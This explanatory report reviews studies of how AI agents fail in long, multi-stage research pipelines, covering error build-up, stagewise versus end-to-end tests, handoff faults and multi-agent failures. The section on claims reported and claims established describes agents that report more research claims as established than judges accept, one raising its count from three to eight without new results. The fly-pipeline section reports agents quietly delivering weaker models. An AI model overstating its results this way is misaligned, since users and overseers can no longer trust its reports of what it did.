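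There is good evidence that METR's tasks are mixed in this way. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had carried the same risk, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of them.

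*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports the same pattern across 26 AI models. If success depended only on the model and the task's length, a model's attempts at a task would all have had the same outcome in about 60% of cases. The observed figure was 83%.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each task's difficulty for AI from all the models' results. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length, except between two and thirty minutes, where it hardly rose. The thirty-minute tasks in this set may happen to be little harder for AI than the two-minute ones. That is more plausible than interpreting the result literally as a hazard rate, which would mean that agents almost never fail between the second minute and the thirtieth.

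The time a task takes a human is an imperfect measure of an agent's risk of failing at it. Longer tasks may require harder thinking as well as more of it, or they may contain long stretches of routine work. To learn whether an agent gets better or worse during a run, researchers need to give it steps of equal difficulty and score each one.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving language models a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and the last turn was no harder than the first.

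All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. A model that stayed 99% accurate on every turn would have an even chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake. Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main comparison, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so inherited errors cannot explain the decline.

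Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained more and more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with an error-free history, so length alone had some effect. It fell further as the share of errors in the history increased, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

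Larger models performed better on longer tasks. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

Sinha and colleagues then tried several remedies. Reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate thoughts before it answers, removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get answers right rather than to continue the text, or because the harness removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation. The models did not refer back to their earlier answers in their reasoning. This protected them from new mistakes but would not correct a total that was already wrong.

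Shortening the context also helped. When Gemma3-12B could see only its most recent turns, it saw fewer of its mistakes and kept going for longer. That works for a running total, where the model needs only the latest value, but a research agent may need a decision it made hours earlier.

Asking the models to check their own work was less successful. At every turn, they had to verify the previous total and recalculate it if necessary. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the checks.

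Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. They read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled it. These are rough estimates, because an agent that repeats a failed action may be copying its own mistake or may not know what else to try.

### When added context disrupts a count

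An October 2026 follow-up, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), shows that different parts of the same work can fail at different times. Serval ran Qwen3-8B with reasoning mode off and gave it a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model had to increase a counter by one, copy a code, add two numbers and recognise any code it had already seen. Serval scored the four tasks separately in 20 runs and repeated the experiment on a second computer.

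The counter never failed in 8,000 steps. The error rates for copying and adding stayed between about 0.4% and 0.5% per step. But the error rate for recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second half.

That rise came from the steps getting harder, not from the model getting worse as the run went on. Codes could recur after 300 records only in the second half, and by then the model also had more codes to confuse with new ones. When a code recurred after 5 or 40 records, the model missed it no more often late in the run than early on. Similarly, a mixture of tasks can make the hazard fall in METR's data.

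Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before every message. The counter failed in all 20 runs, while copying and adding showed no clear change. A list of the codes already seen also broke the counter in every run, even though it reduced duplicate errors by about three-quarters on one of the two computers.

In another experiment, Serval set the counter in one of the model's earlier answers ten too high. The model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. When each later message began with a reminder of the correct value, the model returned to the right count within two steps, again in all 20 runs.

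The reminder also worked against repeated disruption. Over 200 steps with irrelevant text before every message, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs. It failed in none when an exact reminder was added before every message, but in 19 when neutral text of the same length was added instead. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that needed one, 8 recovered for at least five steps, and 4 of those later failed again.

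The experiment used one small model and a trivial count, and its software supplied the correct value, something a real pipeline may not be able to do. The result is still relevant to agents that must keep track of a sample number or a choice of units through a long run. It suggests that the harness should store such values outside the conversation and restate them often.

### Falling across tasks and rising within a run

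METR's curves and the step-by-step experiments are consistent with each other. The hazard can fall across a set of tasks because agents fail the hard ones early, even while an agent becomes less accurate during each run. Self-conditioning begins only after a mistake, so it makes recovery harder but does not affect the hazard of a first failure. In METR's tasks, an agent can often fix a bug before submitting its work, but fewer of those runs will succeed if one mistake makes the next more likely.

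These explanations have different consequences for a pipeline. Suppose the agent with a four-hour horizon and k = 0.6, which completes 74% of one-hour tasks, has to complete four one-hour stages. If its hazard falls during a run, one continuous session could succeed 50% of the time, while four fresh starts would succeed only 30% of the time (0.74⁴), because each would return the agent to the period when its hazard is highest. If the curve instead comes entirely from mixing easy and hard tasks, restarting makes no difference. The success rate would be about 50% if all four stages are equally easy or hard for the agent, and about 30% if their difficulties are unrelated. If self-conditioning is the main problem, fresh starts should help, provided the agent receives correct outputs from the earlier stages.

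The controlled experiments support fresh starts for models that answer without reasoning. Reasoning models now do most long agentic work, and Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in them on a simple sum. METR's data cannot show whether reasoning models improve or deteriorate during a run. It therefore seems unwise to reduce supervision late in a run merely because the fitted hazard is lower for long tasks.

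## Stages tested alone and the same stages tested in a chain

Few teams have tested the same research stages both separately and in a chain, because doing so requires correct inputs for every stage and a fair way to grade every output. Horstmann and colleagues ran both tests on the fly pipeline in June 2026. In October, a team led from Tsinghua University did the same for projects taken from two published machine-learning papers.

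A chain may perform worse than its stages do alone because a stage inherits errors from earlier ones, or because the agent does worse work on a stage during a long run even when its inputs are correct (in-chain degradation). A laboratory can stop an inherited error by correcting the file that contains it. In-chain degradation requires other remedies, such as shorter runs or an agent that handles long runs better.

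### The fly stages on their own

Horstmann and colleagues tested four agents: Anthropic's harness Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's harness Codex with GPT-5.4, and a third harness, Terminus-2, with each of the two models. The agents developed their code on a small part of the data, typically three of the 44 videos, and the team then ran it on the full set. For stages scored video by video, at least 95% of the videos had to meet the standard. Each agent tried each stage three times, for a total of 12 trials per stage.

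| Stage | Standard for a pass | Passes in 12 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Body tracking | At least as accurate as the scientists' tracker | 0 |
| Registration | Centre of the arena within 5 pixels, radius within 2.5 pixels, small errors in the converted coordinates | 8 |
| Movement features | For most features, an average error of at most 1% of the feature's standard deviation | 10 |
| Walking classifier | At least 95% of the accuracy of the scientists' classifier | 11 |
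| Keypoint tracking | Error at most 1.5 times that of the scientists' software | 9 |
| Gait segmentation | Agreement with the scientists' software at least 95% as good as that software's agreement with hand labels | 2 |
| Statistical test | All 60 verdicts right (ten fly lines, two walking speeds, three significance thresholds) | 8 |

The agents did best where they had a clear target. For keypoint tracking, the prompt gave them labelled images and a target error, and they reduced the error from one version to the next. For body tracking, they had no labelled examples and had to judge the quality of their tracks themselves. In four of the eight body-tracking trials with more than one version, the agent submitted a tracker that was worse than its first version.

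The verdicts do not depend much on the exact standards. When Horstmann and colleagues doubled all the tolerances, 92% of trials kept the same verdict, and when they halved them, 88% did. Two stages were close to the pass threshold, however. Codex would have passed gait segmentation in all three trials under the looser standard, and Claude Code would have failed the movement features in all three under the stricter one.

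### All seven stages in one run

The team then gave Claude Code and Codex 24 hours, the raw videos and the instructions for all seven stages. Each agent made three attempts. The table compares their passes in these attempts with their passes on the separate tasks.

| Stage | Claude Code, separate | Claude Code, chain | Codex, separate | Codex, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body tracking | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
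| Registration | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Movement features* | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Walking classifier | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Keypoint tracking | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gait segmentation* | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Statistical test | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

*The team could mark these stages of the chain only after supplying correct body tracks.

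Registration, the walking classifier and keypoint tracking provide the clearest evidence that the agents did worse in the chain. The team scored these stages independently of the agent's earlier outputs. For example, it ran the trained keypoint model on a separate set of test images, so bad body tracks could not lower the score. Together, the two agents passed 16 of 18 trials on these stages as separate tasks and 5 of 18 in the chain. The drop is too large to attribute to chance, although three stages from the same run are not independent trials.

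Part of the drop occurred because the scoring program could not evaluate some of the model files. The six runs should have produced 12 usable models for keypoints and walking, but nearly half of the files did not follow the interface described in the prompt. The agents had the same description in the separate tasks and did not make such mistakes there.

Codex's three chain scores for the walking classifier have a published mean of 1.12 and a standard deviation of 1.95, where 1 is a pass. Since scores cannot be negative, they can vary this much only if two are zero and the third is about 3.4, far above Codex's average of 1.17 on the separate task. Codex could apparently still train a good classifier during a long run but twice failed to deliver one in a usable form. Its keypoint scores show the same pattern, except that the one usable model scored about 0.74, below the pass mark.

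The agents also built simpler models in the chain. Claude Code trained its keypoint networks for fewer passes through the data. Codex stopped using data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images to make a model more robust), which it had used in every separate keypoint trial. The walking classifiers no longer used features computed over several neighbouring frames. A weaker model runs without any error message, so it is harder to detect than a broken interface, which a simple test can catch.

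These shortcuts saved a lot of work. Claude Code took about 8.1 hours and wrote about 197,000 tokens (the units of text a model produces) on the seven separate tasks, but took 5.0 hours and wrote 89,000 tokens on the whole chain. Codex went from 2.4 hours to 1.0 and from 184,000 tokens to 70,000. Neither agent was short of time, since the limit was 24 hours.

Horstmann and colleagues attribute the decline to the agents' difficulty managing long tasks and retrieving details from long instructions. Self-conditioning on earlier mistakes may also contribute. But the agents may instead have accepted lower-quality work on each stage when they had seven to finish. In that case, a harness that sets a separate budget and standard for every stage could reverse much of the decline.

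In six more runs, the agents received only the data and the scientific goal. They merged steps or replaced them with cruder ones, and only body tracking and the final test appeared in every run. The run that merged the most steps got one of the ten fly lines right. But the agents did about as badly on the final test when the prompt listed every stage, so working out the steps does not seem to have been the main difficulty.

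### Putting correct inputs into the agents' code

The statistical test failed in all six runs with full instructions. To find the cause, Horstmann and colleagues kept the agents' code from those runs and changed only its input data.

The researchers began with body tracking, which every agent had failed. They replaced the agent's tracks with correct ones, ran the agent's own code for the later stages on them, and scored the final test. In a second experiment, they replaced the outputs of all earlier stages with correct files and ran only the agent's statistical code. The score is the share of the ten fly lines for which every verdict was right.

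| Inputs | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own outputs throughout | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Correct body tracks, then the agent's own later stages | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Correct outputs from all earlier stages | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Separate task with correct inputs | 1.00 | 0.73 |

Correct body tracks hardly helped because the agents' later stages added their own errors. For example, the agents' gait code still failed in all six runs. Fixing the worst stage of a pipeline may therefore achieve almost nothing while other stages are broken.

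Most of the shortfall disappeared when the final test received correct inputs from all the earlier stages, so it had failed mainly because of errors from those stages. Horstmann and colleagues attribute Claude Code's remaining gap, from 0.93 to 1.00, to weaker statistical code in the chain. That gap is two fly lines out of 30 across the three runs, which is weak evidence. Codex's code from the chain scored slightly higher than the code it had written as a separate task.

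The end-to-end scores are even worse than they look. Across all 12 runs, the agents detected only 1 of 48 significant effects. That implies four lines per run with a real effect, so a program that always reported "no effect" would score 0.60. Both agents scored below that on their own outputs, and a reader of their results would have concluded that disturbing the neurons does almost nothing.

The last stage failed because of errors it inherited from earlier stages, and those errors arose partly because the agents did worse work within the chain. Their registration code and keypoint models were worse than the versions the same agents produced separately, and the results fed into the final test. One could measure how much this decline contributed by joining the separately written stages into a chain and comparing it with the agents' single runs. The joined chain would probably still fail, because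 none of the agents could track the flies well enough to begin with.

### A research project from literature review to paper

In *ResearchFlow-Eval*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared broader stages run alone and in a chain: literature review, research claims, method design, experiment planning, experimental execution, analysis and writing. Their first project came from a paper on decoding movement from brain recordings. The decoder must keep working in new recording sessions, when the electrodes pick up different neurons.

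The team used the paper, which the systems did not see, to derive ten claims that a successful project should establish. Four concern the method, for example that its output stays the same when the neurons appear in a different order. The other six are experimental, for example that the method beats certain rival decoders on data from all three subjects.

In an end-to-end run, a system received a research brief, the data and up to 72 hours. In a stagewise run, it started each stage in a fresh workspace, with documents derived from the paper instead of its own earlier outputs. Three systems did both types of run twice. Two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored every run out of 100, with execution counting for half of the overall score. The table gives the end-to-end average followed by the stagewise average, each based on four evaluations (two runs scored by two models).

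| System | Overall score | Execution score | Claims established, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 45.0 → 66.3 | 40.5 → 60.0 | 1.0 → 4.0 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 57.2 → 73.9 | 52.5 → 83.9 | 1.5 → 7.3 |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 59.5 → 71.7 | 57.9 → 76.8 | 3.3 → 6.3 |

Stagewise runs scored 12 to 21 points higher overall and 19 to 31 points higher on execution. The overall advantage appeared in every run under both judges. Most of the execution advantage came from better results and more complete work on the claims, and less came from getting the code to run.

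The judges ranked the systems the same way but often disagreed on how good a run was. Opus 5 gave the execution stage of Claude Code's second end-to-end run 75.0 points, while GPT-6 Astra gave it 30.9. Some marks were also inconsistent. Opus 5 gave one run full marks for completing all ten claims, which the rubric allows only when each claim meets its criterion. In its separate verdicts, however, Opus 5 counted three of the ten as met. The direction of the stagewise advantage is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

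### Correct inputs that also give hints

The literature review allows a rough check for in-chain degradation, because a system starts it from the same brief in both kinds of run and cannot inherit an error. Codex scored 13 points higher in the stagewise runs and Claude Code 3 points higher, while Kimi Code scored 4 points lower. Doing this stage separately therefore had no consistent benefit, although degradation could still occur later in the chain.

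The inputs seem to account for much of the difference, since a lack of effort doesn't explain all of it. In the first pair of runs, Codex finished the whole project in 18 minutes but spent 73 minutes on the separate stages. Claude Code spent longer on the whole project (5.7 hours) than on the separate stages (3.6 hours), yet it gained the most on execution.

But the inputs were not just correct; they also gave the system extra guidance. When the execution stage was tested alone, the system received an experiment plan with the paper's data splits, the paper's rival decoders and detailed requirements for every claim. In an end-to-end run, the system wrote its own plan, and the judges marked the results against the paper's criteria, which the system had never seen.

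GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran only end to end on this project, illustrates the problem. It tested whether the decoder could cope with losing neurons by keeping 70% of them, but the criterion required keeping only 20%. It also compared the decoder with baselines it chose itself, and measured speed on data shaped like one subject's instead of all three. A competent research team might have made some of these choices. Other failures were real, such as the decoder doing worse than one of those baselines on one subject.

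Part of the stagewise advantage therefore comes from knowing what the judges wanted. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may undervalue valid alternatives to the paper's design. The fly study has less of this problem because its prompts specified the statistical test in both the separate task and the full-instruction runs, and a correct file of gait labels gives no further hint about how to do the test.

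Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a paper on forecasting time series, for which they report one run and one judge. Stagewise scores were again higher for all three systems, by 9, 33 and 33 points. But Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol established all 11 required claims end to end and only 9 stagewise, so a long chain can succeed on some projects. The newer GPT-6 Astra established none of the 11 end to end on the same project, so one success is weak evidence of how often to expect another.

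### Claims reported and claims established

A scientist who receives only the finished project also needs to know which of its conclusions to believe. Jiang and colleagues had the systems log each claim when they considered it established, then compared the logs with the judges' verdicts. In the first set of runs on the brain-recording project, four of the nine systems each reported eight claims as established. Opus 5, one of the two judges, found that they had established one, one, three and four. Across all nine systems, Opus 5 accepted 14 of the 90 claims and GPT-6 Astra, the other judge, accepted 5.

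GPT-5.6 Sol had established its three claims within 16 minutes of starting the experiments. Over the next hour and a quarter, it raised the number it reported from three to eight without establishing any more. Some of the excess arose because the criteria were hidden, so a system could truthfully report success on a narrower claim of its own. The reports are therefore less dishonest than they look, but they still don't help someone who needs the original claim.

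Not every system overreported. Codex with GPT-5.5 reported no claims but had established one, and Kimi Code reported two but had established three. A user could not correct for this by discounting every system's reports by the same amount.

### Software designed for research

Jiang and colleagues ran four systems designed for research, using GPT-5.5, on the long brain-recording project. All four scored lower than plain Codex, a general coding harness, which scored 45.0. ARIS and Orchestra, which add research instructions and tools to Codex, scored 43.0 and 39.2. DeepScientist and AutoResearchClaw, which organise the whole workflow themselves, scored 37.3 and 21.4. AutoResearchClaw stopped at the same stage in both runs, once because of a missing software import and once because it had misidentified the dataset.

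On the forecasting project, Orchestra scored 79.1, slightly higher than the 75.6 for plain Codex with the same model, but it established only 8 claims to Codex's 11. The other three systems again scored lower than Codex. These comparisons are rough, because the systems also ran on different computers and received somewhat different instructions, but they show that adding research-specific steps does not reliably produce a better project.

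### Newer models

The agents that attempted the fly pipeline used models from early 2026, and newer ones may handle long runs better. On the brain-recording project, Codex's end-to-end score rose from 45.0 with GPT-5.5 to 63.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.6 with GPT-6 Astra. Switching from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra raised the score slightly more than giving GPT-5.5 correct inputs did. The gap between end-to-end runs and separately tested stages may not have closed, because a better model may also do better on separate stages.

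Newer models still leave many projects incomplete. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tested ten agent configurations, including ones with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on reproducing 93 published experiments in fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. The evaluators reran every submission from scratch and scored only what the rerun produced. Average scores ranged from 28% to 59%, but the best configuration scored above 90% on only 13 experiments, and no configuration scored that high on 71 of them. Because the stages were not also run separately, these results don't show whether points were lost to errors inherited from earlier stages or to weaker work within a stage.

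### Separating the causes outside research

*Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) comes close to isolating inherited error in a test from finance. An agent using the older model GPT-4.1 turned a client's investment rules into a portfolio in nine stages. With correct inputs at every stage, all 33 portfolios met the rules. When the agent used its own outputs, none of the 33 did, although seven of the nine stages still scored full marks for the inputs they received. The agent had recorded the rules in a form that the next program did not recognise, so several limits disappeared without an error message. Every portfolio failed partly because the test used a single set of rules and software that could not express some of the limits, but the test still shows that the scores of single stages may be a poor guide to the result.

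*SCIRIGOR* (2026) provides some evidence of the same pattern in scientific analysis. GPT-5.6 on a low-effort setting scored 97.9% for drawing claims that agreed with its own results, but only 47.2% for the accuracy of those results. About half of its claims were wrong, even though it made very few errors in the last step, interpreting the results.

A test in mathematics instead removed errors carried over from earlier steps. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, split 354 problems into intermediate steps and tested six models on each step separately. They then gave the models the whole problem along with the steps and their correct answers. On 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, a model solved every tested step at least once in eight attempts but never solved the whole problem. After the team removed likely marking errors, the range fell to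 24% to 37%.

This apparently large effect of combining steps, which wrong inputs cannot explain, may reflect the difficulty of the final step, which combines the earlier answers. Wang and colleagues left that step out of the separate tests because its answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem. They also chose problems on which a small model could do the parts but not the whole, so the percentages do not apply to mathematics problems in general. For a research pipeline, the result is a reason to test the stage that combines the earlier results, even when all the other stages have passed.

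Giving each stage to a fresh agent might help if long runs make agents careless, but *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) suggests that it can also reduce performance. On 120 arithmetic problems, pipelines in which each later stage saw only the previous stage's output did worse than a single call to the same model for three of the four small models tested, with no clear difference for the fourth. An agent that sees only the previous output also has little information for detecting errors in it. When the experimenters inserted one error at the first stage, the pipelines kept only 23% to 67% of their error-free performance.

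## What goes wrong when one stage hands over to the next

An agent that sees only the previous stage's output can go wrong because that stage made a mistake, or because its work was correct but the output left out information the agent needed.

*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data analyses, applies a strict test for the first case. It labels a wrong answer as inherited only if the current step has no obvious error of its own, uses the faulty earlier output, and would probably have been correct if that output had been correct. For the second case, *DrugCoding* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often it happens. It compared three drug-discovery agents and separated choosing the wrong operation from giving the right operation the wrong inputs. On one benchmark, the agents failed 36 evaluations in total, and in 14 of those only the inputs were wrong.

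### Faults in what passes between stages

Some handoffs fail because two programs represent the same thing differently. Chemistry pipelines are prone to this because they so often convert molecules from one format to another. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes agents that turn a line of text into a structure file and then into the input for a program that simulates how a drug binds to its target. *Chemistry by Design (CbyD)* (2026), a dataset of routes for making complex molecules, documents errors in converting drawings to SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as text. One ester was converted correctly when its label faced one way, but with the label reversed it came out as two disconnected pieces and lost some of the information about its three-dimensional shape.

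In another drawing, the converter left the abbreviation "Tol" as an unknown atom. That error is less dangerous because no element has that symbol, so the next program will probably reject it. The broken ester is more likely to get through because SMILES allows disconnected pieces, which chemists use to write salts.

A file can also arrive intact but without the information needed to interpret it, such as its units, the sample it describes or the data points to leave out. *TxBench-PP* (2026), a benchmark of early drug research, includes an analysis of a CRISPR screen, which cuts and disables genes to find those that cells need. Short guide sequences direct the cuts, and some guides match several places in the genome. One agent combined the guides into a score for each gene without first removing those with several matches, and families of similar genes filled its list of essential genes. A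 later stage that receives only the gene scores cannot correct this, because the scores don't show which guides went into them.

Sample identity can get lost in a similar way. In *Same molecule, Different Knowledge* (2026), researchers gave language models the structure of one molecule with the name of another. Answers about what the molecule was or what it treated largely followed the name, while answers about whether it contained a benzene ring stayed close to those given for the structure alone. A single swapped name could therefore produce a report that mixes facts about two molecules. The models rejected obvious mismatches much more reliably than mismatches between similar structures, which is a problem for drug research because the compounds in a series usually resemble one another.

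Sometimes one stage's output doesn't meet an assumption that the next stage relies on. gentic.news reports an Anthropic test in which Claude Sonnet 4 had to retrieve Ebola virus sequences from a database. The right number was 266, but three runs of the same prompt returned 106, 15 and 5. Estimating when an outbreak began requires a reasonably complete set, and the missing sequences moved the estimated origin from 2014 to 1922. Every sequence in the file may have been genuine, but the next stage had no way to detect that others were missing.

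Later steps can also treat a provisional guess as fact. In an example from *AgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for finding the source of agents' errors, a person gives the agent an unverified claim at step 8, and the agent states it as its conclusion at step 10. When asked to find where the error began, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked step 10 rather than step 8. Later evidence may not help much. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) examined one agent's failed runs on two discovery benchmarks. In about a quarter of them, the agent recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis.

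The effects of a bad handoff can take a while to appear. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) compared clean and deliberately disturbed runs of the same science problems and found that some disturbances had no visible effect until the agent reused the affected information several turns later.

### A corrected file and an uncorrected agent

In *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, Mukherjee (September 2026) described a chemistry agent that was checking whether a molecule had a known hepatobiliary side effect, one that affects the liver or bile ducts. The agent made a small mistake and kept going. Mukherjee is concerned about what happens when a wrong answer becomes the basis for the next decision.

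*From Tool State to Scientific Action* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment that tracked errors from one decision to the next on a different safety question. Drugs that block hERG, a channel in heart cells, can disturb the heart's rhythm, so developers test compounds for hERG blocking. An agent used predicted scores to choose compounds for a limited number of laboratory tests. Faulty graphics processors made some of the scores slightly wrong, but these were still ordinary numbers, so the usual checks for invalid values did not catch them.

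The wrong scores changed 39 testing decisions. The shortlist still had the same number of compounds labelled as blockers, so anyone who judged it by that count would have seen nothing unusual.

Yi and colleagues tried two repairs after the agent had already used the faulty scores. Replacing the prediction file with a correct one recovered none of the 39 decisions; the agent's conversation still contained the old values. Returning the agent to a state saved before it read the scores, and giving it verified ones, recovered all 39. In Serval's counting experiment, the correct value went straight into the conversation and the model recovered every time, so a correction apparently has to be put where the agent will read it.

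A smaller test by Yi and colleagues supports this. They had agents check scientific claims against published abstracts and compared 24 pairs of runs. The agent cited different evidence in 6 pairs when its history contained faulty search scores. Repairing only the search tool left 7 pairs different, while repairing both the tool and the history left 2, the same number as when both runs were fault-free.

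These hardware faults probably rarely matter in practice. Yi and colleagues also made 382 comparisons without first selecting cases where the fault had changed the search ranking. The agent's verdict differed in 2 of them, which is as often as it differed between two fault-free runs.

### Openhagen Worlds

Researchers can measure how often errors pass down a whole chain only if they know the right answer at every stage. Lorup (2026), in *Openhagen Worlds*, built such chains from simulated investigations. A program generates a hidden system, such as a faulty circuit board or a network of chemical reactions, and the agent chooses experiments within a fixed budget. In the longer tasks, called campaigns, the agent must answer three, five, or at least eight questions in turn about the same system.

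The agent cannot change an answer after committing to it, and later questions depend on earlier ones. In one engineering campaign, the agent first works out how a machine's inner control loop behaves and commits a controller for it. It must then study the rest of the machine through that loop. The budget is too small to solve every stage from scratch, and a campaign succeeds only if every answer is right.

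The table shows the results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a fast commercial model. The scripted solver is a program that reasons exactly from the same observations. The stage figures cover only campaigns in which the agent reached the last answer.

| Campaign | First stage right | Later stage right | Whole campaign right | Scripted solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three stages | 81–85% | 55% (third) | 47% | 94% |
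| Five stages | 81–85% | 49% (fifth) | 32% | 92% |
| Eight or more stages | 81–85% | 38% (eighth) | 11% | 92% |

Lorup argues that most errors start early and spread, because later stages are no harder on their own but depend on earlier answers and records. The model reached the last answer in 310 five-stage campaigns and got everything right in 107 of them. Of the other 203 campaigns, 103 first went wrong in stage one or two, 54 in stage three or four, and 46 in stage five.

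These counts are weak evidence that the early stages are especially error-prone. If every stage had the same success rate, about 81%, when all earlier stages were right, there would also be 107 complete successes, and about 108 campaigns would first go wrong in the first two stages because more campaigns are still intact at that point. The actual rates, under the same condition, were about 82% per stage for the first two stages, 86% for the next two and 70% for the last. So the last stage was the hardest even when everything before it was right, perhaps because it relies on the most earlier material.

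There is better evidence that errors spread. The model got the fifth stage right in 49% of the 310 campaigns, or about 152. Of those, 107 had no mistakes at any stage, so about 45 must come from the 157 campaigns with an earlier error. The fifth answer was right 70% of the time when the first four were right, and only about 29% of the time after a mistake. Some of that gap must come from the difficulty of the problems rather than from errors carried forward. The model solved 96% of five-stage campaigns in one family of problems and none in several others, and a hard problem will tend to produce errors both early and late.

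The model also had too few tokens to reason with. Lorup limited it to 16,384 tokens per call, and it hit that limit on 27% of its decisions. Lorup then reran one instance of each problem at the model's highest reasoning effort, with up to 393,216 tokens per call.

| Tasks | Limited budget | Large budget | Scripted solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 84 instances | 32 | 57 | 79 |
| 42 campaigns | 13 | 28 | 41 |
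| 14 campaigns of eight or more stages | 2 | 7 | 13 |

The larger budget and higher effort together closed about half of the gap to the scripted solver. The stage-by-stage figures come from the limited runs, so they probably show a steeper decline than the same model would have at full effort.

### Notes that leave out the numbers

A stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved all 14 of the five-stage campaigns it tried but only 8 of the 14 longest ones. In the longest campaigns, older results disappear from the agent's view, so it has to hand information over to itself by writing what it will need in a notebook. In one family of campaigns, where the agent finds contaminated samples by testing them in groups, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate fell from 96% with five stages to 6% with eight or more.

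Lorup then gave GPT-6.1 Sol still longer campaigns and read 123 of its failed runs. The model repeatedly lost values, either because it hadn't written them down before they disappeared or because its notes mentioned them without giving the numbers. None of these runs failed because of a badly formatted answer. In one campaign modelled on a drug project, the model had to take a compound from binding and potency tests, through studies of how it behaves in the body, to a dose. It completed 6 of 32 such projects, while the scripted solver completed 26.

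These campaigns limit memory by design, whereas a real pipeline could keep every result in a database. That would solve only part of the problem, because the agent would still have to look up the right value at the right time.

### Handoffs between several agents

Dividing a project among several agents adds handoffs. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues read records of multi-agent systems working mostly on programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks, and sorted the failures into 14 types. About a third of the failures arose between agents, for example when one agent withheld information, ignored what another had told it, or did not ask about something unclear. The rest came from how people had specified the task and designed the system, or from poor checking of the result.

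In one example, an agent in charge of a phone application had the required format for the login name but did not pass it to the supervising agent, which did not request it. The supervisor stopped trying after several failed logins. Each agent did roughly what its role required, and testing either one alone might not have exposed the problem.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team across 180 combinations of model, structure and task. In an independent team, the agents work in parallel without communicating, and the system combines their outputs. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns the work and reviews the results. By their measure, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times relative to a single agent, and centralised teams 4.4 times.

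These factors are more useful for ranking the team structures than for predicting how often a project will fail. They cannot mean 17 times as many failed tasks, because the single agents already failed far more than 6% of their tasks, and 17 times that would exceed 100%. The ranking makes sense, because a coordinator that reads each output before passing it on has a chance to stop a bad one.

The effect on final scores depended on the task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parallel parts, a centralised team scored 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the one before, every team structure scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Most research pipelines are more like the planning task, at least from one stage to the next. It therefore seems sensible to use several agents for parallel work, such as reading many papers, and to be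 more reluctant to split dependent stages among them.

### The record of clinical laboratories

Hospital laboratories have decades of experience with a chain whose middle stage is automated. A doctor orders a test, someone draws the blood, labels the tube and sends it to the laboratory, a machine measures it, and the result goes back to the ward. Plebani and Carraro recorded the errors in a Padua laboratory for urgent tests over three months (*Mistakes in a stat laboratory*, Plebani and Carraro, 1997) and repeated the study ten years later (*Errors in a stat laboratory*, Carraro and Plebani, 2007).

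| | 1997 study | 2007 study |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 40,490 | 51,746 |
| Confirmed errors | 189 | 160 |
| Arose before the measurement | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Arose during the measurement | 13.3% | 15.0% |
| Arose after the measurement | 18.5% | 23.1% |

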